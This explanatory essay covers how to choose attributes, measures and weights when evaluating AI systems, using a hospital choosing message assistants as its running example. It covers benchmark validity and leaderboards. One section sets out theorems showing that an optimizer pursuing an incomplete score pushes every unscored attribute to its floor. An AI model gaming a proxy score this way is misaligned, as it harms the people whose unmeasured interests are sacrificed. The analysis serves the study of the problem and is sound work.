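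A monist who keeps asking why something matters will always reach the same good, the single end at the top of the tree. If that good is well-being, then privacy, equal treatment and doctors' free evenings are all means to it. A pluralist who asks the same question will reach several goods that matter for their own sake.

For the monist, the weight on missed messages is an estimate of how much they reduce well-being compared with lost hours of doctors' time. This is a factual question, so the hospital could get it wrong. A pluralist can use research on these effects to set weights lower down the tree, but has to make a value judgement about how the ends at the top compare.

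It also affects which attributes belong in the tree. Suppose a contractor reads 500 patients' messages out of curiosity and never tells anyone. If no patient suffers or finds out, a monist about well-being sees no loss in the reading itself, although the lax security is still a danger. A pluralist who values privacy in itself counts the reading as a loss and gives privacy its own branch.

The two views can disagree about whether a list is redundant. Suppose assistant C answers everyone in two days, while assistant D answers English speakers in one day and an equally large group of other patients in three. The average wait is two days with either. If harm rises in proportion to the wait, a monist has no reason to prefer C. If harm rises with the square of the wait, the average harm is 4 with C and 5 with D, so the monist prefers C because it is better for health. Adding "equal treatment" to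 the monist's list would count that advantage again. For a pluralist who thinks unequal treatment is bad in itself, better health and equal treatment are two advantages of C, and both belong on the list.

Pluralists can support their view by pointing to what people lose even when they choose well. A hospital that picks B over A gives up some of its doctors' free time, and the patients' greater safety doesn't seem to replace it. If well-being were all that mattered, a larger gain should fully make up for a smaller loss. A monist can reply that the doctors still have something to regret because they lose while the patients gain. This reply is weaker when the same person has both the gain and the loss.

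A monist's list of *measures* may be as long as a pluralist's. Nobody can measure well-being directly with enough precision to choose between two message-sorting systems, so the monist will count missed messages and waiting times too.

### Two official lists

Evaluators don't have to start from nothing. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

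- validity and reliability (it does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it)
- safety
- security, and resilience when something goes wrong
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability (people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means)
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control

NIST is currently revising the framework.

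The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, which extends a general model of software quality. For example, it changes the definition of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*). The current edition dates from 2023, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024) is the identical European version. ISO says a second edition will replace the 2023 edition, and its members finished voting on a draft in March 2026. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* gives July 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the new edition.

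The draft has separate models for the product, its quality in use, and the services around it. The main additions are the service model and an entry for environmental sustainability. The table compares the two lists on a few things people at the hospital might care about.

| Concern | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the urgent messages | Valid and reliable | Functional correctness |
| Letting staff overrule or stop the assistant | Mentioned under safety | User controllability; intervenability |
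| Treating groups of patients equally | Fair, with harmful bias managed | No heading of its own; would fall under societal and ethical risk mitigation |
| Using little energy | No entry | Environmental sustainability (draft only) |
| Price | No entry | No entry |

NIST leaves out price and usefulness because its list is about trustworthiness. Organisations weigh costs and benefits later, when they decide whether to deploy the system. The ISO/IEC model is closer to an engineer's view of a product, so it covers control and performance in more detail and fairness in less. Neither list includes anything as specific as the telephone queue.

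Both lists also mix means with ends. NIST, for example, wants explainable systems largely because people can debug, monitor and audit them more easily. Transparency appears in both the product model and the quality-in-use model of the ISO/IEC draft, so adding up scores for every entry might count it twice. ISO and IEC don't propose such a total. They offer the model as a common vocabulary and as a list people can use to check their own requirements for gaps, which is a sensible way to use either document.

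Neither document specifies how much weight to give each item. NIST says that analysis can reveal trade-offs, such as between accuracy and interpretability, but that resolving them depends on the values relevant to each setting.

### What happens to an attribute nobody scores

Since no list is likely to be complete, it is worth knowing what happens to the attributes people leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this with a mathematical model of a person who relies on a robot to improve the world. The model makes four main assumptions:

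- The person cares about *L* attributes, and more of any of them is better, other things being equal.
- Resources are limited. A state of the world *s* is possible only if *C(s)* ≤ 0, where the cost *C* rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.
- The robot's score depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*, and rises with each of them. The robot goes on changing the world until the score approaches its maximum.

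Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute. That would raise the score, so the process could not have settled yet.

The second theorem is about how much this hurts the person. Let *U(s)* be the person's utility, and pick any level *u*, however low. If the floor of a missing attribute is low enough, pushing the score towards its maximum will eventually bring utility down to *u* or below. This is guaranteed exactly when the set of states with *C(s)* ≤ 0 and *U(s)* ≥ *u* is compact for every *u*, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.

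Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example with two attributes, *x* and *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose *x* is how well an assistant sorts messages and *y* is how clearly it writes replies. Its developer starts with 3 of each, and customers see a score for sorting only. The developer might then improve the score as follows:

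| Sorting (scored) | Clarity (not scored) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the developer has unused resources, so it can improve sorting without reducing clarity. After that, every gain in sorting reduces clarity by more than the gain is worth, and the last step lowers clarity by one point to raise sorting by 0.08. If the score had included both attributes, the developer could have reached 3.32 on each, for a utility of 6.64.

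A lower floor on clarity would mean a greater loss, because sorting can never get above about 4.32 however much clarity the developer sacrifices. If clarity could fall to −5, for example, sorting would be 4.32 and utility would be −0.68.

Neth thinks the second theorem captures the problem badly. It doesn't show that pursuing an incomplete score always makes things worse. If the developer starts with 2 of each attribute, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because the floor stops clarity from falling far enough to outweigh the gain. The compactness condition also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although incomplete scores can do harm when there is such a limit.

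The simpler condition Neth proposes is that some unscored attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If this condition holds, then by the first theorem, pursuing the score to the end must leave people worse off than when they started. The condition holds for the developer who starts at 3 and 3, since no state with zero clarity gives more than 4.25. It also seems a reasonable description of many real products, which are tolerable in most unmeasured respects.

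Both theorems concern the long-run effects of optimizing hard for a single fixed score. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers questioned how far the results apply to current real-world settings. A hospital that tests three assistants and buys one isn't optimizing in this way, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. If the candidates stand at (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3.2, 3.3), the one that sorts best is also the best overall, and ignoring clarity does no harm.

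But suppose the five rows of the table are five products on the market. A hospital that looked only at sorting would buy the last and worst of them, even though it made only one choice. The harm from leaving out an attribute therefore depends on what developers were doing before the evaluation. If they have spent years competing on the same public score, that competition has already shaped the products the buyer is choosing from. An incomplete list of attributes is much safer in a private evaluation that developers have never seen than on a famous leaderboard.

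Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can avoid the loss by changing which attributes the score includes as the robot works. Their method requires knowing how much each attribute currently matters. Neth objects that people usually resort to an incomplete score because they can't measure all of this. A less ambitious remedy is to stop pursuing the score once people can tell that things are getting worse, even if they can't say by how much. For a leaderboard, this might mean retiring a score when users start complaining about models that rank highly on it.

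### Construct validity

Even an attribute on the list can go unmeasured if its test measures something else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard from psychology, construct validity, to AI and defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. A valid test of message sorting for the hospital would cover all the important kinds of emergency (content validity) and use messages like those patients really send (ecological validity). Its results would predict how many emergencies the assistant misses later (predictive validity). They would also correlate with the results of other tests of the same skill (convergent validity) and correlate less with those of tests of different skills, such as spelling (discriminant validity).

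Bean and colleagues reviewed how well language-model benchmarks meet such standards. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

The review also found that few tests were realistic. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about invented conversations. In 12.3% of cases, the researchers took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available. Reusing questions this way can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it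 is weak evidence of how well the model handles awkward numbers.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, assessed 24 widely used benchmarks against 46 criteria and also found that most did not report statistical significance. This omission could be serious for the hospital. On a test with 200 urgent messages, a miss rate of 3% for assistant A means about six missed messages, and a rate of 1% for B means about two. If both assistants' true miss rate were 2%, a gap of four or more would still occur by chance about one time in five. A test with 2,000 urgent messages would make the difference clear.

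The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also does not cover benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and those benchmarks may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues illustrate their standards with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. A high score is less clear evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models have also scored much lower on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that the training data for some of them included the original questions or close copies.

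### When two tests of the same thing disagree

Two benchmarks that measure the same attribute should rank models in much the same order, while benchmarks that measure different attributes should agree less. To test this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis because models' scores were too close together or depended too much on answer format.

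A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. An evaluator who gives knowledge and reasoning separate weights may therefore be counting one general ability twice. By contrast, safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing, such as bias, often correlated weakly, so a model's bias ranking could depend heavily on which benchmark the evaluator chose.

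How similarly two benchmarks ranked models often depended more on their format than on their subject. When Desai and colleagues used both to predict this similarity, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject (0.275 against 0.138). The clearest divide was between benchmarks marked by another language model and all others.

BBQ, the test of stereotyped answers that HELM also used, shows that a test can largely miss the attribute it is meant to measure. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Developers often report this accuracy figure as their only result on bias when they release a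 commercial model. Anyone who uses it for the "fairness" branch of a tree is probably counting reasoning twice and barely measuring fairness.

Researchers designed over-refusal benchmarks to test whether models turn down harmless requests, a fault that tests of refusing harmful requests would miss. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other, so an evaluator needs both.

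Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak correlations don't prove that the safety tests are bad. The Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs that need not rise and fall together, and "bias" may likewise have several parts. If so, the remedy is to split the branch and find a measure for each part. The analysis also did not separate out general ability, so knowledge and reasoning may overlap only because larger and newer models are better at both.

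### From test results to results in use

A buyer cares most about predictive validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines it for tests of common sense by comparing models' scores with their results on separate tasks that depend on understanding what people mean. It also examines whether the scores improve predictions for unfamiliar families of models when the researcher already knows a model's size and its results on general tests. Two benchmarks, False Beliefs and TRIP, helped most consistently, but overall the scores predicted performance unevenly. Reworked versions of older benchmarks ranked models much as the originals had and predicted little better, so cleaning up a test may not make it more useful.

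*CivWorldBench* (2026) is more encouraging. Models forecast events in simulated multi-agent worlds, and their scores correlate with their scores for forecasting real events. An artificial task can therefore be a reasonable measure if someone has checked it against the real task. The kind of check also matters. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity give conflicting results for economic benchmarks for frontier AI, so evidence about how scores relate to each other can't replace evidence about what they predict.

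These comparisons are still mostly between one test and another. The hospital could get closer to real use by running both assistants on last year's messages. It already knows which of those patients turned out to be seriously ill, so it could directly estimate how many emergencies each assistant would have missed. This would not show whether doctors become less careful once they rely on the assistant, so the hospital would have to keep counting missed messages after the purchase.

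## Setting the weights

Once a hospital has chosen its attributes and measures, it still has to compare results in different units. Suppose it is choosing between three AI assistants that draft replies to patients' messages for staff to check. (They are unrelated to the assistants in the earlier examples.) In trials they get these results:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 94% | 90% | 84% |
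| Serious errors per 1,000 replies | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost per reply, in cents | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Gap between language groups, in percentage points | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The last row is the difference in acceptable replies between English speakers and other patients. A writes the most acceptable replies, C is best on every other attribute, and B is second on all of them. To choose, the hospital must decide how good each result is and how much each attribute counts.

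### Turning results into values

To put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 with a value function, the evaluator first chooses a range for each attribute. This hospital uses 80% to 100% for acceptable replies, 5 to 0 for serious errors, 12 to 2 cents for cost, and 10 to 0 points for the language gap. If value rises in a straight line along each range, the results become:

| Attribute | A | B | C |
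|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Serious errors | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Cost | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Language gap | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A straight line implies that going from 80% to 85% is worth as much as going from 95% to 100%, which people often don't believe. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of a crisis-response service. Raising its capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points on a 100-point value scale, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

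The guide recommends finding the shape of such a curve by asking for midpoints. The evaluator might ask clinicians for the percentage *x* at which going from 80% to *x* is as big an improvement as going from *x* to 100%. If they say 86%, that point gets a value of 0.5. Asking the same question about each half of the range gives the points worth 0.25 and 0.75, and the evaluator draws a line through all the points. With straight lines on either side of 86%, A, B and C would get 0.79, 0.64 and 0.33 for acceptable replies. A value function can also peak partway along the range, which would suit an attribute like Moonshot's hacking score, because the company wanted some ability but not too much.

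### Why "How important is safety?" is a bad question

A weight applies to a particular range of results, so asking people how important each attribute is doesn't determine the weights. Nearly everyone will say that safety is very important, whatever the range. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, another British government guide, gives the example of a family choosing a car. The family may rightly care most about safety, but if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should have very little weight in the choice.

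The hospital could almost ignore the difference in serious errors if the three assistants made between 1.0 and 1.1 per 1,000 replies, but little else would matter if they made between 1 and 100. People who are asked about importance without a range have to imagine one, and a doctor and an accountant may imagine very different ones. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another, and a question about importance includes neither amount. In his earlier book on value-focused thinking, Keeney called insensitivity to the range the most common critical mistake.

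Swing weighting puts the range into the question. For the hospital's managers, it might go like this:

1. The evaluator describes an imaginary assistant with the worst result on everything. It writes 80% acceptable replies, makes 5 serious errors per 1,000, costs 12 cents and has a 10-point language gap.
2. The managers say which single attribute they would most like to move to its best level. They choose cost, so the swing from 12 to 2 cents scores 100.
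3. They choose again from the remaining attributes until they have ranked them all. Four attributes take three choices, because the last one is then obvious.
4. They rate each swing against the first. Going from 80% to 100% acceptable replies gets 75, going from 5 errors to none gets 50, and closing the language gap gets 25.
5. The evaluator divides each rating by the total of 250, which gives weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.3 for replies, 0.2 for errors and 0.1 for the gap.

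The trade-off method doesn't use ratings. The evaluator looks for two options that a person finds equally good, which *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* explains is enough to work out a trade-off. For example, the evaluator might offer managers one assistant with 100% acceptable replies at 12 cents and another with 80% at a lower price, then adjust the lower price until they have no preference. If that happens at 4.5 cents, which has a value of 0.75, replies must have 0.75 times the weight of cost. Suppose a price drop from 12 cents to 7 would also exactly make up for having 5 errors instead of none, and a drop from 12 cents to 9.5 would do the same for a 10-point gap instead of none. Errors then get 0.5 times the weight of cost, and the gap gets 0.25 times. Dividing each of the four weights by their total gives the same weights as before.

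People may not be able to name an exact price. *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds* describes a method for medicines that finds only upper and lower bounds. If managers would take the cheaper assistant at 4 cents but not at 5, their weight on replies is between 0.7 and 0.8 times their weight on cost, which may be precise enough for the hospital.

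Trade-offs also make an unreasonable weight easier to notice. These managers would pay 5 cents more per reply to remove 5 serious errors per 1,000, which is $50 per 1,000 replies, or $10 per serious error. Few people would defend that figure if a serious error can put a patient in hospital, although a weight of 0.2 on errors sounded harmless. Here a higher figure would not change the managers' choice, because the assistant they end up preferring also makes the fewest errors.

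### Which method to trust

In theory, when a criterion's range is halved, people should halve its weight before the evaluator rescales the weights to add up to 1. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that people who rated importance directly ignored the range. On a scale where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, Fischer's results were 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs, according to *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009). Putting the range in the question therefore helps a great deal, but people still adjust too little.

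In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, the trade-off method was the least internally consistent of the methods tested. Swing weighting was more consistent, but its weights agreed poorly with those of managers at the US Department of Energy. "Pricing out", in which people state how much money each improvement is worth, matched the managers' weights best. The hospital could reasonably start with swings, convert them into trade-offs such as $10 per serious error, and let people revise their answers.

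Two other families of methods are common. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare attributes two at a time on a nine-point scale of importance. *Stakeholder priorities for sustaining operations and maintenance of school sanitation facilities*, which used AHP in Kampala, describes how a matrix calculation turns the ratings into weights and a "consistency ratio" measures how far the ratings contradict each other. For example, someone who rates replies twice as important as cost, and cost three times as important as the language gap, should rate replies six times as important as the gap. The ratio can catch ratings that break this rule, but perfectly consistent ratings can still be meaningless if nobody mentioned the attributes' ranges.

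Conjoint analysis infers the weights from people's choices between complete products. This is closer to real shopping, but it needs many choices and a statistical model. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* compared one version of conjoint analysis with swing weighting among lung cancer patients, and describes swing weighting as a method researchers consider simpler.

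Studies have often found that the same people give different weights when different methods are used to elicit them. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had people apply five methods to their own decisions, partly to find out why. An evaluator who publishes weights should therefore also publish the questions used to elicit them.

### Three groups and three winners

Suppose the hospital asks clinicians, managers and patients about the same swings and gets these weights. The last three columns show each assistant's total. (Adding weighted values makes sense only if the trade-off between two attributes doesn't depend on the level of a third.)

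| Group | Replies | Errors | Cost | Gap | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.60** | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Managers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | **0.70** |
| Patients | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | **0.57** | 0.50 |

Each group prefers a different assistant.

The clinicians' weights look suspicious once the hospital converts them into trade-offs. They imply that ten more acceptable replies per 1,000 would make up for two more serious errors, or five replies per error. If the clinicians moved weight from replies to errors, they would switch to B once the weight on errors passed about 0.22. They would then be treating one serious error as about as bad as losing 13 acceptable replies. The hospital should ask them directly how many acceptable replies they would give up to avoid one serious error, because the answer could change their choice.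 The shape of the value function also matters. With the curve that puts the midpoint at 86%, A's lead over B among clinicians falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

The managers and patients disagree less than the table suggests. Government Analysis Function guidance recommends scoring the benefits on their own and comparing them with the cost afterwards. If the managers drop cost and rescale their other weights to add up to 1, their totals for A, B and C are 0.45, 0.57 and 0.50, the same as the patients' to two decimal places. Both groups then rate B the best assistant. They need to discuss whether B is worth an extra 4 cents a reply, or $4,000 a year for a hospital that sends 100,000 replies.

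Evaluators can check whether a result depends on the exact weights by changing them slightly and recalculating. In an example from *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others by five points each, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. In the guide, this is a reason to discuss the two leading options further.

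### When the range depends on who is competing

The hospital fixed its ranges before comparing the assistants. Many evaluators instead give 0 to the worst system they tested and 1 to the best. This looks neutral and avoids an argument about what the ranges should be.

On these scales, B gets 0.60 for replies, 0.67 for errors, 0.60 for cost and 0.83 for the language gap. C gets 0 for replies and 1 for everything else. If the managers keep their weights, they still prefer C, by 0.70 to 0.64.

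Now a fourth company offers assistant D, with 92% acceptable replies, 3 serious errors per 1,000 and a 5-point gap, at 52 cents a reply. No manager would buy it, but it widens the cost range to between 2 and 52 cents. B's 6 cents now looks almost as good as C's 2 cents, and B's value for cost rises from 0.60 to 0.92. B's total rises to 0.76 while C's stays at 0.70, so the managers now choose B instead of C.

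The managers are wrong to keep a weight of 0.4 on cost after its range has become five times as wide. If ten cents mattered that much, fifty cents should matter five times as much. If they adjusted every weight to its new range, cost would have about 0.86 of the total weight, and C would win again. The hospital's fixed scales avoid this problem. They give D's cost a value of −4, which puts D last and leaves the others where they were.

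The fast fall in AI prices makes this a practical problem. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose A, B and C all become 13 times cheaper. Rescaling from worst to best gives them the same values for cost as before, so managers who keep their weights will still choose C. But C now saves them only about a third of a cent per reply compared with B, down from 4 cents. If a cent still matters as much to them, they should switch to B, which does better on the other three attributes taken together. A leaderboard that rescales prices every year but keeps a fixed weight on cost would not reflect this change.

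Monat gives an example with three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 on each of fuel economy, performance and style. If each scale runs from the worst of the three cars to the best, the cheapest car scores 7.0 out of 10 and the most expensive scores 3.0, even though the most expensive is best on everything else and costs only $200 more. Monat proposes asking the buyer what prices would be excellent and terrible. If the buyer says $12,000 and $20,000, the three prices get almost the same value and the most expensive car wins.

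In an experiment with a similar choice, 42 people used both approaches. With fixed scales, all of them ranked the second-best car above the worst. With swing weights and scales set by the three cars, 14% ranked the worst car above the second-best. This is good evidence for fixing the range in advance, though Monat chose cars with nearly equal prices because scales set by the options are weakest in that case.

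Monat goes further and argues that with fixed scales people can simply rate importance, which most participants found easier than rating swings. This is less convincing because participants' idea of a terrible price ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and a weight on price means something quite different at each end. It is safer to fix the range first and then ask about the swing.

### Exchange rates from a leaderboard

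A public leaderboard can't interview every visitor, so it needs default weights. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a way to calculate them in *Dynaboard* (2021), a system at Facebook AI that ran submitted language models on identical hardware. It measured each model's performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combined them into a "Dynascore":

Dynascore = the sum, over all attributes, of *w* × *M* / *r*

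*M* is the model's result on an attribute and *w* is the attribute's weight. The exchange rate *r* is how much of that attribute is worth one point of performance. If 0.5 gigabytes of memory were worth one point, for example, a model that saved 2 gigabytes would get 4 points before weighting. Performance gets half the total weight and the other attributes split the rest equally, so with five attributes each of the other four gets 0.125. Ma and colleagues worried that equal weights for all five would favour useless models that are fast and need little memory. A program that always gives the most common answer, for instance, scored 100 for both fairness and robustness, because changing the input never changes its answer.

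The method calculates the exchange rates from the submitted models. To get the rate for memory, it sorts the models by performance. For each neighbouring pair, it divides the difference in memory by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign, and then averages the results over all pairs. It does the same for the other attributes.

One pair of models can dominate that average. On a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, DeBERTa and RoBERTa differed by 0.47 points of performance and 0.89 gigabytes, or 1.9 gigabytes per point. ALBERT and T5 differed by 0.13 points and 8.44 gigabytes, or about 65 gigabytes per point. The six pairs in the published results average about 12 gigabytes per point. Leaving out the ALBERT and T5 pair lowers the average to about 1.4, which would make each gigabyte saved count roughly eight times as much. Ma and colleagues acknowledge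 that many language test sets are too small for a gain of even 0.1 points to be statistically significant, so a difference that may be mostly noise can determine how much memory use counts in the overall score.

A more basic problem is that the models builders produced may not show what users want. Ma and colleagues interpret the rate as what builders, as a group, gave up for a point of performance, but builders can choose only among the models they know how to make. If they can find no way to gain a point without using 2 more gigabytes of memory, they may do so, but this doesn't show that a phone company would accept the exchange. In a market, builders would learn from users who refused to pay for the extra memory, but a model can appear on a leaderboard without anyone buying it.

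The builders' incentives make this worse. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had complained a year earlier that leaderboards rewarded accuracy and ignored the resources models used. If builders responded by using memory freely to gain a fraction of a point, saving memory will count for almost nothing at the calculated exchange rate. The Dynascore would then reproduce the preferences its designers wanted to avoid.

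Sometimes there was no trade-off. On the sentence task, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa on performance, fairness and robustness. The method needs a rate for every pair, so it assumes that the gain in performance should have lowered the other scores, and counts the difference as a trade-off anyway. If every model had the same fairness score, the formula would divide by zero. Ma and colleagues interpret this case as builders treating fairness as infinitely valuable. In swing weighting, by contrast, an attribute on which all the options are equal gets a weight of zero.

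The Dynascore does have advantages over the common method of measuring how many standard deviations each model is from the average. That method ranked T5 below the program that always gives the most common answer, because T5's memory use was so unusual. Ma and colleagues also present their rates only as a starting point. Visitors can change the weights and see the models re-ranked immediately, and anyone who reports a Dynascore should give the dataset, weights and date. Still, many people will never change the default settings, so it matters where they come from.

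More recent tools start from the user's priorities. *HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) ranks 71,274 models with a weighted sum and shows how much each criterion contributed to the result. A language model turns the user's request into criteria, and the user can adjust the priorities. This makes the weights visible, but a user who rates "speed" as important without seeing the range of speeds faces the same difficulty as the hospital's doctors.

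### When the weights matter

Some choices don't depend on the weights. If one assistant is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on at least one, it *dominates* the other, and no set of positive weights can put the worse one ahead. Weights also matter less when systems that do well on one attribute tend to do well on the rest.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued against worrying about weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Formulas that gave every predictor the same weight could predict outcomes such as students' later success better than experts did, and about as well as formulas with statistically fitted weights. Equal weighting works best when the predictors are positively correlated and everyone knows whether a higher or lower value of each is better.

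*Does technique matter*, a newer study of health decisions, has a similar finding for groups. The average value of the option was about 46% of the maximum whichever method people used to set the weights. Individual results varied more, ranging from 38% to 59% when people compared criteria in pairs. Most methods had only 15 participants, so the study could easily have missed modest differences between them.

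The hospital's attributes conflict, so it can't rely on Dawes. With equal weights, C gets 0.70, B gets 0.60 and A gets 0.28. But C wins largely because three of the four attributes happen to favour it. If the hospital split "acceptable replies" into accuracy, clarity and tone, and each assistant kept its current value for replies on all three, equal weights would put B ahead of C by 0.57 to 0.53. Dawes could also check which formula best predicted a fact, such as a student's later grades, but the hospital has no such fact for checking how many cents a serious error is worth.

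Equal weighting is nevertheless common on public leaderboards. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) reports that leaderboards such as MTEB usually take a simple average across datasets. MTEB compares text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. It has four datasets for grouping French texts by topic, and models' scores on three of them are highly correlated. A simple average therefore gives three-quarters of the weight to what may be nearly the same test. In English, scores on five of the nine datasets are highly correlated with one another.

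Gjorgjevikj and colleagues reduce this double counting by picking one dataset at random from each correlated group, and they check whether the ranking changes when they pick different ones. This makes sense only when the datasets in a group measure the same ability, which the heart-attack and stroke tests discussed earlier do not.

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also use two methods that calculate weights from the scores. MEREC gives more weight to attributes whose removal changes the overall results more. CRITIC gives more weight to attributes on which systems differ a lot and whose scores are less correlated with the others. When each attribute is scaled from worst to best for the three assistants, CRITIC gives 0.49 to acceptable replies and about 0.17 to each of the other attributes. Acceptable replies get so much weight because A leads on them and trails on every other attribute.

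CRITIC uses only the numbers, so these weights would be the same whether "serious errors" were spelling mistakes or deaths. It can show which attributes distinguish the systems, but someone still has to decide how much those differences matter.

The same applies to indices that fit a statistical model to many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, gives each AI model one capability number and estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A benchmark's influence then depends on how closely its scores follow the models' general capability. This works well for comparing models tested on different benchmarks, but poorly for deciding whether a hospital should accept more errors to save money. If models' safety scores don't rise with their general capability, the index will barely reflect safety, however much people care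 about it.

### Asking people about heart transplants

Asking people is a practical way to set weights, even for very difficult choices. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues did this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) for the rules that decide who gets a donor heart in the United States. Earlier studies had mostly asked whether one patient should come before another, or compared patients' characteristics using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Zilberstein and colleagues thought this confused means with ends, so they asked about the results of the whole system instead.

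Participants saw two sets of results side by side and chose one or answered "too close to call". One option might have 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 95 fewer transplants than the other. The screen gave both the rates and the yearly totals, so people could see how large each difference was. After each answer, an algorithm ruled out weights that didn't fit it and picked the next pair to narrow down the rest.

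The 26 people who finished needed about 40 questions on average, and one needed 74. Their average weights, for objectives scaled from 0 to 1, were:

| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Surviving a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Getting a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
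| Transplants for patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter journeys for donor hearts | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each person then answered ten more questions as a test. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% without the "too close to call" ones. Many of the misses were narrow, and accuracy rose to 91.2% if predictions that were wrong by no more than 0.1 in total value also counted as correct. The researchers also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, in case people's reasons were too subtle for a weighted sum. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time and the best language model 79.2%.

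Zilberstein and colleagues then used the average weights to train a new policy for allocating hearts, and tested it in a simulation with real patient records from April to December 2019. The best possible allocation, made with perfect knowledge of the future, had a total value of 0.466. They report that the current policy achieved 0.308, or 66% of that, and the new one 0.441, or 95%.

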